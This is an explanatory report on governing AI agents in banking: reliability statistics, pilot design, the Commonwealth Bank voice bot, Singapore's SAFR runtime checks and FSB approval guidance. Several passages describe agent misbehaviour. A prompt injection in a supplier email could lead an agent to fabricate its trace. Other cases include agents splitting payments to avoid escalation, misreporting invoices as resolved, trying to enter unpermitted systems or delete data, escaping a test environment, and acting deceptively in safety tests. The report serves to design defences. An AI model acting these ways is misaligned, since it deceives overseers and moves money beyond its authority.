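Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to settle a dispute and gets each step right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, it will complete the whole task correctly about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). To complete the task correctly 99% of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.95% of the time. At 99% a step, a four-step task like BNY's address repair would succeed about 96% of the time, which is one reason to keep an agent's job short.

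The steps in a real task are rarely independent. An agent that misreads an account number in step two may get every later step wrong, while one that checks its work may catch and correct the mistake. The calculation is still a useful warning against judging an agent by how well it performs single steps.

A success rate also hides whether the agent can repeat its successes. Repeated-trial reliability, written pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeded c times in n attempts at a task, researchers estimate it as

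pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successful ones, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k from all n. They then average the result over all the tasks. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a success rate of 75%. But only 15 of the 28 possible pairs of attempts contain two successes, so its pass^2 is 54%. Its pass^4 is 21%, and its pass^8 is zero.

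The Bank-World tasks with a simulated manager show how much this can matter.

| Model | Successful attempts | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 18 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 14 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 19 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 22 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

Grok passed the widest range of tasks but couldn't pass any of them every time. Sol passed fewer tasks, but it passed five of them every time. A bank would find Sol easier to govern, because the bank could consider Sol for those five tasks and exclude the 11 it never passed. With Grok, the bank would not know in advance which attempts would fail.

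The same drop appears in τ-Banking, where GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of tasks on a single attempt but only 20.6% on all four attempts. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) tests consistency with difficult simulated customers who show emotions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded on all three attempts in 38% of the banking tasks.

Even eight successes in eight attempts don't prove that an agent is reliable. An agent that fails 31% of the time still has about a 1 in 20 chance of passing a task eight times in a row.

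### What a clean pilot shows

The same reasoning applies to a pilot without a single failure. If an agent fails in a share p of cases, the chance that it gets n independent cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the pilot can't rule out 0.3%. At 10,000 actions a day, that would be 30 failures a day.

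| Clean cases in the pilot | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures a day at 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

One failure in 1,000 cases would raise the upper bound to about 0.47%. The calculation also treats all failures alike, although a wrong £5 refund matters far less than a misrouted £5 million payment.

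### Why real pilots prove less

The 3/n rule assumes that the pilot's cases are independent and resemble those the agent will handle in production, but banks have good reasons to violate both assumptions.

A careful bank starts with easy cases. Suppose it pilots its disputes agent on 1,000 simple refunds and sees no errors. In production, one case in ten is complicated, and the agent gets 5% of those wrong. At 10,000 cases a day, it would make 50 daily mistakes on a kind of case the pilot never included. Pilot cases can also be too similar. If all 1,000 refunds came from customers of the same shop, the pilot may have tested little more than one situation.

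Reviewers can make the agent look better than it is. If it makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases and they correct all 20, no customer notices anything wrong. If the bank then stops the reviews and the agent handles 10,000 cases a day at the same error rate, 200 mistakes a day will go uncorrected. The bank therefore has to count the agent's errors before reviewers correct them.

A reviewer's agreement also doesn't prove that the agent was right. In one Bank-World attempt, Grok put $10,105.91 into a customer's operating account after noting that the customer hadn't said how much he wanted there. The simulated manager saw the transfer afterwards and told the agent to leave it. The customer wanted only $6,000 in the account, but a pilot that relied on counting managers' complaints would have recorded the transfer as a success.

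Rare events may not occur during the pilot. A situation that arises once in 10,000 cases has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a pilot of 1,000 cases, but it would arise about once a day in a production system that handles 10,000 cases a day. Some problems also arise only when several agents work together. *From Tasks to Teams*, which proposes a way to audit groups of financial agents, identifies hazards that ordinary scores don't show, such as out-of-date information and agents interfering with each other's work.

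The calculation also fails for hostile users, because they don't arrive at random. A fraudster who finds a request that works will repeat it and may tell others. A pilot with employees or invited customers is unlikely to include fraudsters, so a bank should pay people to attack the agent before criminals do.

Finally, the agent may change after the pilot, even if its model stays the same. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, gave agents a memory for lessons from earlier τ-Banking attempts. When the agents also received the correct solution after each failure, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. Improvement was uneven, though. Mistral Large, which in one experiment learned only whether it had passed or failed, failed about 12% of the time on tasks it had passed on the previous attempt. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory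 system, but their result makes a general point: a bank that lets its agent learn on the job is soon running a different agent from the one it piloted. (The section on the United States covers retesting after a change.)

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia told its union that it would cut 90 jobs, including 45 it planned to replace with an AI voice bot on its enquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*.

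The Finance Sector Union disagreed. It said in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* that call volumes were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

On 21 August the bank reversed its decision on the 45 jobs. It admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", according to Crozier (2025), in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), citing the Australian Financial Review, adds that the bank conceded workloads had increased. Chief executive Matt Comyn said the bank had apologised to staff. They could keep their jobs, look for another role at the bank or leave, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips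 on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*.

The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. Suppose customers made 40,000 calls a week before the bot was introduced and 45,000 afterwards, and the bot handled 2,000 of the 45,000. The bot would have saved staff 2,000 calls, but they would still have had 3,000 more to answer than before. To measure the bot's effect, the bank needed to compare calls sent to the bot with similar calls that went straight to staff over the same period.

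The claimed saving also looks small compared with the number of jobs. If the bank meant 2,000 fewer calls a week, that is about 44 for each of the 45 employees, or nine per working day. Each call would have had to take around 50 minutes to fill a normal working week.

The bot may not have been an agent. Crozier reported that it triaged incoming calls, and a bank spokesman described it as automating simple queries, according to Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025). Neither description shows that it planned its own steps or could change a customer's account. The coverage leaves out whose credentials it used, how the bank could stop it and what it recorded. The only published evidence of its performance was the number of calls, which the union disputed. The case is therefore more useful as a warning about measurement than as evidence of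 how often agents make mistakes. It also shows how a misleading result can weaken the human fallback, because the bank nearly lost 45 people who could answer the calls the bot didn't handle.

Phone calls are hard for AI agents. In Sierra's tests outside banking, voice agents completed 31% to 51% of tasks on a clear line but only 26% to 38% with background noise, accents and interruptions. Agents often misheard a name or email address and then couldn't confirm who was calling. A pilot in which employees phoned from a quiet office would probably have missed these problems.

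### Gathering better evidence

A bank can replay past cases, run the agent beside staff without letting it act, and release it gradually.

**Replaying past cases** is fast and puts no customer at risk. The bank could give its disputes agent 30,000 old disputes, including extra examples of rare frauds, and run them again after every update. It would first have to remove anything staff added to each file later, because that could reveal the answer to the agent. It should also keep some cases from the developers, who might otherwise adjust the agent to pass only the cases in the test.

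Old files have gaps that testing can't fill. If the bank refused someone a loan, it never found out whether she would have repaid it. If the agent asks a customer something that the original employee didn't ask, the file won't contain the answer.

**Shadow running** tests the agent on current cases without letting it act. An employee settles each dispute as usual, while the agent records what it would have done. The employee shouldn't see the agent's answer before deciding. Where they disagree, a third person should judge both answers without knowing which is which, because the employee may be wrong. This also gives the bank an error rate for its staff, which Bank of Singapore has not published for its manual reports. But since the agent doesn't act, the bank still can't see how customers respond to it or whether it would carry out its decisions correctly. That is a serious gap, because in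 Bank-World's tasks without a manager, agents reached the right main decision in 574 attempts but failed to complete the required actions in 173 of them.

**Gradual release** tests the actions themselves. The bank might give the agent a random 1% of its 10,000 daily refunds and leave the rest to staff. After 30 days the agent would have handled 3,000 refunds, enough to bring the upper bound down to 0.1% if all were right. If it actually failed 1% of the time, it would make about 30 mistakes in that period, compared with 3,000 if the bank had released it fully on the first day. The other 99% of refunds also give the bank the kind of comparison that Commonwealth Bank needed. (The section on the United Kingdom covers live testing with the regulator.)

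The bank should decide before the release what counts as a failure, how many it will accept and who will stop the agent. For example, it could stop the agent at the second wrong refund in the first 1,000 cases. This rule would stop an agent with a failure rate of 0.5% about 96% of the time. It would also stop a much better agent, with a failure rate of 0.1%, about 26% of the time. A looser rule would cause fewer false alarms but let more bad agents through, so the choice depends on how much harm a wrong refund does. For more serious failures, such as a payment without approval, the bank might stop the agent after the first one.

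If the team doesn't set the rule in advance, it can keep testing until the agent passes. An agent with a failure rate of 0.3% has only a 5% chance of getting 1,000 cases right in a row. But if the team restarts the count after each failure, with a small fix that doesn't help, the agent has a 40% chance of at least one clean run in ten tries. The bank should therefore keep the results of the failed runs and count them when it decides.

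Each stage also has to last long enough for mistakes to be discovered. A customer may not notice a wrong refund until her next statement, if at all, so the bank has to check a random sample of finished cases itself.

Some actions need such a low error rate that no practical pilot is long enough to prove it. To show with 95% confidence that an agent misroutes no more than one large payment in a million, a bank would need to observe about three million such payments with none misrouted. A bank that can't accept a higher risk than that needs another safeguard before the money moves, even if the pilot had no errors.

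## Singapore's proposal to check each action before it is carried out

A runtime check is one such safeguard, because it tests each proposed payment before the bank carries it out. On 3 July 2026 MAS published a design for these checks in a 22-page white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). The paper came from BuildFin.ai, a MAS programme for developing AI in finance. According to *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026), MAS wrote it with eight banks and technology firms, including HSBC, J.P. Morgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa. Boksic quotes the white paper at length, but he was writing for Treblle, which sells software for monitoring traffic between computer systems and would gain if banks adopted SAFR.

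The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it doesn't indicate what MAS may require later. MAS doesn't operate a SAFR service, so a bank that wants these checks has to build or buy them.

The white paper says that banks validate models before deployment and audit decisions afterwards, but nobody examines an agent's action when the agent proposes it. It also criticises the way agents now refer cases to people, through "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag" with no deadline and no audit record. Finally, it objects that each institution has built its own guardrails, which don't work with anyone else's.

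### The four components

Before it acts, an agent submits a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The envelope includes a trace of the agent's tool calls, the data it retrieved and the checks it performed. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components that use this envelope:

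1. **Agent identity** matches the request to a registered agent and verifies it against that agent's entry in the registry. No other check starts until this one is complete.
2. The **controls repository** is the bank's rulebook. It holds rules from the bank's own policies, regulation, product terms and the mandates that users give their agents. Some are fixed tests, such as a limit on exposure. Others deal with problems specific to AI, such as weak evidence, and often produce a probability instead of a yes or no.
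3. The **disposition engine** assesses the action against those rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate to a person, auto-execute, or observe, which lets the action proceed but flags it for monitoring.
4. The **audit log** records every decision. It is append-only, so nobody can edit or delete an entry, and tamper-evident, so any interference leaves a trace.

How strict the disposition engine should be depends on how reversible the action is, how much money it involves, how badly it could affect a customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is.

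SAFR requires the audit log to be independent of anyone with an interest in how events are described later. The same reasoning applies to the other components, because limits can't constrain an agent that can change them.

| | Information it needs | What the agent must not control |
|---|---|---|
| Governance envelope | The action, the reasons, the evidence and the trace | A separate record of the tool calls and the data they returned |
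| Agent identity | The agent's claimed identity, its credential and its registry entry | The registry, and the test of the credential |
| Controls repository | The type of action, the client, the amount and the agent's mandate | The rules and the mandate |
| Disposition engine | The applicable rules, and facts about the five factors | The thresholds, and the source of facts such as which payees the client has confirmed |
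| Audit log | The envelope, mandate, rules applied, outcome, basis for the outcome and time taken at each stage | The log |

The agent must also have no way round the checks. If it can reach the payment system through an employee's screen as well as through SAFR, the checks are optional. *Faramesh* (2026), a general design for controlling agents, makes this its central requirement: a mandatory boundary between an agent's reasoning and any action with an effect. (The section on BNY and Goldman Sachs covers the credentials that help to enforce such a boundary.)

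A bank can install SAFR in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. In native integration, the agent produces the governance record before each action. In the gateway model, separate software intercepts the requests that an existing agent sends to other systems. The gateway receives the actual request, which is harder to fake, but may not receive the agent's reasons for making it. Native integration captures those reasons but relies on the agent to report them. A bank could use both and compare the results.

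### A failed payment of S$40,000

Suppose a bank in Singapore uses an agent to repair failed payments. A restaurant chain tried to pay a supplier S$40,000, but the money came back because the supplier had closed its account. An email in the chain's file gives a new account number, and the agent proposes to send the money there. The supplier may have changed banks, or the email may be from someone posing as the supplier, which is a common fraud.

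The agent's envelope contains the amount, the reference of the failed payment and the new account number. It gives the closed account as the reason for resending. The trace shows that the agent looked up the failed payment, read the email and searched the client's list of payees.

The agent identity component confirms that the request came from the registered payment-repair agent and that its registration is still active. It blocks requests from agents that are unregistered or that the bank has suspended.

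The controls repository then returns the agent's mandate to resend failed payments of up to S$50,000, along with three rules. The original payment must have come back, or the supplier could be paid twice. The new account must pass sanctions screening. If the client hasn't confirmed the new account, an employee must phone the client on a number the bank already holds.

The disposition engine's decision now depends on whether the client has confirmed the account and whether the rules are available. SAFR lets each institution configure its own rules, so the outcomes below are based on this imaginary bank's.

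| | Known payee | New payee | Rules service unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | The client confirmed the new account last month and has already paid into it | The new account number appears only in the email | The bank can't retrieve the mandate or the rules |
| Agent identity | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Controls repository | Returns the rules, and the payment meets all of them | Returns the rules, and the client's confirmation is missing | Returns nothing |
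| Disposition engine | Auto-execute, or observe because of the amount | Escalate | Deny until the service returns |
| Audit log | The evidence of the client's confirmation and the rules applied | The missing confirmation, then the employee's decision and reasons | The outage and the blocked request |
| The S$40,000 | Goes to the new account | Stays with the client until an employee has confirmed the account | Stays with the client while staff take over |

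The first two cases differ only in what the bank knows about the account number. The supplier's name is familiar in both, so a rule that checked only the name would allow a payment to a fraudster. The bank also has to look up the client's confirmation itself rather than accept the agent's word for it, because that confirmation determines whether the agent's payment is allowed.

When the engine escalates the new-payee payment, the employee needs more than a button marked "approve". AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends that a request for review include the action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the history of what the agent has done so far. It also recommends a time limit, after which the case goes to a second reviewer or falls back to a safe default. Here the safe default is to leave the money where it is. (The section on the Financial Stability Board covers whether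 reviewers catch errors.)

The employee's approval should apply only to this payment. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* reports that finance chiefs are moving approval outside the agent and tying it to the exact amount, recipient and account. Without that link, the agent could get approval for one account number and then submit another.

Blocking payments when the rules service is unavailable may leave a supplier unpaid over a weekend, but letting them through would allow a criminal to bypass the check by disabling the service. The list of controls from LatticeFlow AI, which sells AI assurance software, includes denying actions when the approval infrastructure fails and maintaining a fallback. A saved copy of the rules would keep some payments moving, but it might lack a fraud warning that the bank added that morning.

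The fallback can cause a duplicate payment. If an employee sends the S$40,000 by hand during the outage and the agent tries again when the service returns, the supplier gets S$80,000. The payment system can prevent this by accepting only one repair for each failed payment, whoever submits it.

### Rules that nobody wrote and facts that nobody has

A check can enforce only the rules the bank has written. Suppose the fraudster had persuaded the restaurant chain to confirm the false account a month earlier and had waited for a small payment to go through. The S$40,000 payment would then have met every rule, and the bank would have sent it. A better rule might catch the next such case, but the bank usually thinks of such a rule only after somebody has lost money.

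SAFR would measure how unusual an action is and test the quality of the evidence, so that a bank doesn't need a separate rule for every type of fraud. This should help when a client has an established pattern of payments. For example, a S$40,000 payment stands out if the client normally pays that supplier S$3,000 a month. Boksic correctly objects that a bank can't detect anomalies if it doesn't already track normal behaviour. New clients present a similar problem because they have no history, even at a bank with excellent records.

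Tests that produce probabilities also make mistakes. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 repairs a day, of which five are fraudulent, and an evidence test flags 95% of the fraudulent ones and 2% of the honest ones. It would flag about 25 repairs a day, and about 20 of those would be honest. It would also miss one fraudulent repair every four days on average. That may be a good result compared with no test, but it doesn't justify letting through every payment the test doesn't flag.

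A more awkward weakness is that the envelope contains the agent's own account of its work. The white paper acknowledges that hostile instructions in the material an agent reads could lead it to fabricate an internally consistent trace. For example, hidden text in the supplier's email might tell the agent to report that the client had confirmed the account, and all the fields in the envelope would then agree.

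Boksic recommends comparing the envelope with an independent record of the agent's traffic, which Treblle sells. The advice is sound despite his commercial interest in it. If the agent reports looking up the client's confirmation but the record contains no such request, the bank has good reason to stop the payment. However, the bank can't tell from this comparison whether the email was genuine, because the agent might accurately report reading a document that a criminal wrote.

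The same email could also mislead the disposition engine if the engine uses a language model that reads the supplier's message, including the hidden text, to decide how risky the payment is. AWS therefore advises banks and other users to use fixed rules for the authoritative classification, with a model's assessment as an optional addition. In the payment example, the bank could let a model change "auto-execute" to "escalate", but not the reverse.

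*Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes a Barclays research system that "reads the mind" of agents built on language models and flags when they are about to do something risky. If it works, it could usefully complement SAFR because it does not rely on an agent's stated reasons, which may not be its real ones.

### When every step passes

Two actions that are each permitted can together produce a forbidden result. Suppose the bank also has a customer service agent that may update payees' details. At 9:00 that agent reads the fraudulent email and enters the new account number. At 9:05 the repair agent searches the list, finds the account and proposes to send the S$40,000 to an apparently known payee. Both agents have stayed within their mandates, and no person has confirmed either step.

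Maker-checker exists to prevent this problem, although here neither agent intended to get round the rule. The bank could require a person to confirm any account that an agent has added, or treat every account as new for 30 days after a change. Both remedies require the controls repository to have a record of who changed the list and when, and the repair agent's envelope doesn't show that information.

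Splitting a payment is a simpler way to defeat a check. If the bank escalates payments above S$10,000, an agent could send the supplier four payments of S$10,000, and none would be escalated. An agent may do this without bad intentions, because it is looking for another way to complete a S$40,000 payment that was refused. SAFR's controls include exposure limits, so a bank can cap the running total for each client and payee.

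Even a running total can fail when several agents act at once. Suppose the client has S$50,000 left of its daily limit, and two agents each propose a payment of S$40,000 in the same second. If the service checks the balance for both requests before either payment goes out, it will approve both, and the bank will pay S$80,000. To prevent this, the service has to reserve the first S$40,000 before it assesses the second request.

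*Model Risk Management for Agentic AI*, an online companion to a paper on governing agents in financial services, focuses mainly on the whole sequence of an agent's steps rather than on each step alone. It sorts agents into four tiers, from assistive to critical autonomous, with stronger controls for the higher tiers. Considering the whole sequence would help with split payments, but this is harder to apply when the harmful sequence runs across agents in different departments. Some harms also don't form a sequence. In the lending simulation by de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, agents that each passed a local fairness check still produced unequal approval rates together.

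### Delay, and a new point of failure

The automatic part of a check need not take long. The *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, open-source software that tests agents' actions against rules, has a stated median time of 0.012 milliseconds per rule. At that rate, a hundred rules in a row would take about 1.2 milliseconds, too little for someone repairing a payment to notice. These times cover only testing the action against the rules. The bank also has to look up the agent, fetch the client's records, screen the account and write to the log, and each of these steps may take much longer.

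Human review causes most of the delay. If the agent proposes 1,000 repairs a day and the engine escalates 5% of them, staff have 50 cases to review. At six minutes each, including a phone call, that is five hours of work. If a bank set its thresholds low enough to catch every doubtful payment, clearing the queue could take longer than the manual process did.

The checks can also fail. If each of SAFR's four components were available 99.9% of the time and failed independently, all four would be available about 99.6% of the time (0.999⁴). The bank's agents would then be unable to act for about 35 hours a year, compared with about nine hours if they depended on a single component. An outage on payday could stop thousands of payments at once. The bank needs enough staff to handle the urgent ones and apply the rules themselves while the service is down.

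A wrong rule may do more damage than an outage because people will take longer to notice it. If someone enters the repair agent's limit as S$500,000 instead of S$50,000, the service will enforce the wrong limit exactly as entered. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) warns of a similar danger on shared platforms, where one template that gives too much access can affect every agent at once. Banks should therefore test and approve changes to the rulebook as carefully as changes to an agent.

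However, putting every action through SAFR makes it a natural place for a kill switch. If the bank suspends an agent in the registry, the agent's next request will fail at the first checkpoint.

### Trials so far, and rival designs

According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026), MAS says industry members have applied SAFR to payments and treasury operations, wealth management and client engagement, though "applied" could mean anything from a diagram to live use. Fintech News Singapore identifies the firms in the examples as Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, Manulife, and OCBC with Bank of Singapore. These accounts mention faster and more consistent work, but give no figures for how many harmful actions SAFR stopped, how many legitimate ones it blocked or how long the checks took.

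MAS has invited firms to help write later versions. It expects its new Future of Finance Institute to support industry pilots and experiments in a sandbox, a controlled setting for trying new products, as WealthBriefingAsia also reports. A bank considering SAFR could first run it beside its existing controls, without letting it block anything, and see which past frauds it would have caught.

Other designs for runtime checks differ from SAFR mainly in how they decide what an agent may do. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes the example of a bank agent that makes transfers and updates payees. The paper defines an agent's authority as the overlap between what the customer has authorised, what the bank's representative may do and what the task requires. In the case of the failed payment, the repair agent's mandate goes up to S$50,000,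 but the client authorised only S$40,000 and the task is to repair one payment. The agent could therefore send S$40,000 to the supplier and nothing more.

The Five-Plane design is also stricter about actions that the bank can't undo. It requires explicit authorisation for any irreversible action with serious consequences, whereas SAFR treats reversibility as one of five factors, so the other four might outweigh it. Under the Five-Plane design, even the payment to the known payee might need its own authorisation. This would prevent some losses but require many more approvals, because most bank payments are hard to reverse.

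*Context Is Not Authority* (2026) proposes SAGE-Fin, a design for agents in financial markets. It checks an agent's proposal at the point where it would take effect as a claim, a policy or an executed order. The principle in the paper's title applies to the supplier's email, which the agent may read and use as context but which gives nobody permission to change where the money goes.

None of these designs would let an outsider judge whether a bank's checks work, because the rules and logs stay inside the bank. Hsu, a former acting head of the US banking regulator the OCC, and colleagues propose a standard profile for each agent. The profile would state how autonomous the agent is, where it operates, which actions it may take and which controls contain it. The bank could assert these facts itself, test them in its own systems, or have an independent assessor run the same tests. The bank's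 claim would fail if, for example, a control appeared in the documents but not in the running software. Changing the model or widening the agent's credentials could also invalidate the profile. The proposal, which is a working draft, would complement SAFR: SAFR checks whether an individual payment may go out, and the profile would give a customer or supervisor evidence about the agent that proposed the payment.

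### MAS's guidelines on AI risk

SAFR is optional, but MAS's separate guidelines on AI risk set supervisory expectations. MAS proposed them on 13 November 2025 and took comments until 31 January 2026, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025). It published the final version on 7 October 2026, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI.

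The guidelines are final but not yet in effect. According to Digital Policy Alert, MAS expects institutions to meet the provisions on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on controls and capabilities from 7 October 2028. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* explains that the draft had proposed a 12-month transition. Institutions have therefore gained an extra year to meet the provisions on controls and capabilities, which include testing, monitoring and human oversight. These matter most for an agent that moves money.

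By the first date, an institution should have an inventory of its AI that lists approved uses and accountable people, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. It should also be able to assess each system's risk, including how much autonomy it has. Basic policies are enough for low-risk uses such as proofreading emails, but credit decisions need much stronger controls. Institutions also remain accountable for AI they buy, so a bank that bought an AI-based disposition engine couldn't blame the supplier for a wrong decision.

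Under the guidelines, the bank would record the payment-repair agent in an inventory, assess what could go wrong, test the agent and monitor it. SAFR is one way to enforce the resulting limits on each payment. Its agent registry could draw on the bank's inventory, and its audit log could supply evidence for monitoring. But a bank that installed SAFR without testing its agent properly would fall short of the guidelines. A bank could also meet the guidelines with a different kind of control, such as having a person approve every payment.

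Both documents are linked to MindForge, an AI risk project that MAS leads. In March 2026 its 24 participating firms produced a toolkit that includes a 173-page operational handbook, according to The Business Times' *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions*. The handbook is meant to help firms put AI risk management into practice. SAFR extends the toolkit to the moment when an agent acts. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for agents, and has not committed to requiring runtime checks.

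## The Financial Stability Board's guidance on human approval

When an automatic check escalates a payment, as in Singapore's SAFR design, the outcome depends on the employee who receives it. A bank has to decide which actions need a person's approval and find out whether that person catches mistakes. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) addressed both in a draft on 10 June 2026 and revised its advice in a final report on 15 October.

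Neither version is binding, and a bank that follows the 12 sound practices must still comply with local law. However, the FSB strongly encourages directors and senior managers to refer to the practices. The FSB will update them as the technology develops, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026).

The FSB's draft practices are voluntary, but the law firm Skadden expects them to influence how supervisors work (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), a trade body, argued in its response that they should not become prescriptive supervisory expectations. Even without such expectations, a supervisor could ask a bank why its payment agent doesn't need human approval.

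### The controls in the draft

The table applies the draft's main controls to an example agent that pays a bank's own suppliers. The agent reads invoices, matches them with purchase orders and prepares the payments. The €50,000 limit is invented because the FSB set no amounts.

| Control in the draft | How the bank might apply it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited actions | The agent may never change a supplier's bank details | It may ask another agent to make the change |
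| Approval checkpoints | An employee approves any invoice that doesn't match its purchase order | Nobody looks at a false invoice that does match |
| Dual authorisation above a set value | Two employees approve any payment over €50,000 | Each may assume that the other has checked it |
| Restricted access to payment systems | The agent prepares payments and an employee releases them | An employee who releases 200 at once may not open any of them |
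| Limits on contact with other systems | The agent can't open links in invoices or send messages to other agents | The invoice itself may contain hostile instructions |
| Audit trails | The bank keeps the invoice, the agent's steps and the approvals | The record helps only after the money has gone |
| Monitoring for unusual tool use | Security staff receive an alert if the agent searches payroll records | An agent that misuses its ordinary tools causes no alert |

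The Financial Stability Board suggested "human approval or dual authorisation" for large transactions, but did not say whether an agent can be one of the two authorisers. If the supplier agent counts as one, a €2 million payment goes out after only one employee has looked at it. A bank that wants two people to check the payment should write that into its rule.

Under the draft, a bank may keep an agent away from outside data, software and other agents until it is confident that the agent can use them safely. This gives the bank an orderly way to widen the agent's access between a pilot and production. The draft doesn't specify how much testing should justify that confidence.

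The draft's example for monitoring is an agent that queries more databases than its task needs or opens customer records more broadly than it should. The draft also suggests recording the agent's reasoning at each decision, the tools it used and how it interpreted success. A record of that interpretation could show that the supplier agent reported 40 unmatched invoices as "resolved" when it had only marked them as duplicates.

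People who helped build an agent may be slow to admit that it has a fault. The FSB therefore advised having other staff monitor it and documenting who is responsible at each stage. It also described kill switches of different strengths, from a complete shutdown to a gradual handover to people.

### What changed in October

The FSB's final report calls for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report published by CNA. The FSB said it strengthened this part of the guidance because of feedback on the draft, financial institutions' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve.

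These changes build on the draft, which already advised banks to require approval for high-risk actions. The draft also matched the amount of oversight to each use's importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability, and that principle remains, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). The final version puts more emphasis on defining the conditions for approval in advance.

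The final guidance therefore keeps approval checkpoints and strengthens them. The published summaries don't cover the other controls individually, so they don't show whether the FSB kept its draft wording on dual authorisation, access to payment systems or unusual tool use. The FSB is unlikely to have dropped all of these, since it strengthened its advice on agents, but a bank should check the final text before copying the draft into its own rules.

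A case study in the final report illustrates why human approval needs other controls alongside it. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a large life insurer whose testers manipulated agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. Such an agent may not stop at a checkpoint for approval, so the systems around it have to block the action.

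The FSB revised its guidance after two incidents involving AI agents. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to CNA. In a UK safety evaluation, agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions online, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

### Setting a trigger

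The simplest trigger is an amount of money. A bank can estimate a sensible amount by comparing the cost of a review with the loss it is likely to prevent. A review pays for itself when

payment × chance of error × share of errors that reviewers catch > cost of the review

Suppose a review takes six minutes and the reviewer costs the bank €40 an hour, so each review costs €4. The supplier agent gets one in 1,000 payments to established suppliers wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of its errors. The break-even payment is €4 ÷ (0.001 × 0.8), or €5,000. If the agent gets one in 100 payments to new suppliers wrong, the break-even payment falls to €500 for those suppliers.

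A single threshold would not suit both new and established suppliers. At €5,000, the bank would skip worthwhile reviews of payments to new suppliers, while at €500, staff would spend much of their day reviewing payments to established suppliers, where most reviews cost more than they save. This is the practical argument for basing triggers on risk as well as value.

The formula assumes that the bank loses the full amount of every wrong payment. If the bank usually recovers half, both thresholds double. The formula also leaves out harm to anyone but the bank. A bank that wrongly refuses a mortgage may lose only some interest, while the applicant may lose a house. For that kind of decision, the type of action should trigger human approval, whatever the amount.

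A bank also has to decide what triggers human approval. The Financial Stability Board's draft gave the example of people stepping in when an agent's output has a low confidence score. This is useful as an additional trigger, but it won't catch errors the agent makes with high confidence. The bank's own systems should apply the rules on amount, payee and type of action, because the agent can misapply them.

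### Why the FSB dropped "synthetic employees"

The draft advised banks to adapt their human resources controls to agents "in a way that treats them as synthetic employees". The FSB removed this advice in October. The final report instead warns firms that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret a goal in a way nobody intended, according to CNA.

There was a good argument for comparing agents to staff. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* interpreted the comparison as putting identity, access rights and assigned responsibility at the centre of agent governance. Banks already have routines for managing these for their staff, whereas an agent that a developer set up two years ago may have no owner and a login that still works. Treating agents like staff can address this, as at BNY, where digital employees have their own credentials and supervisors.

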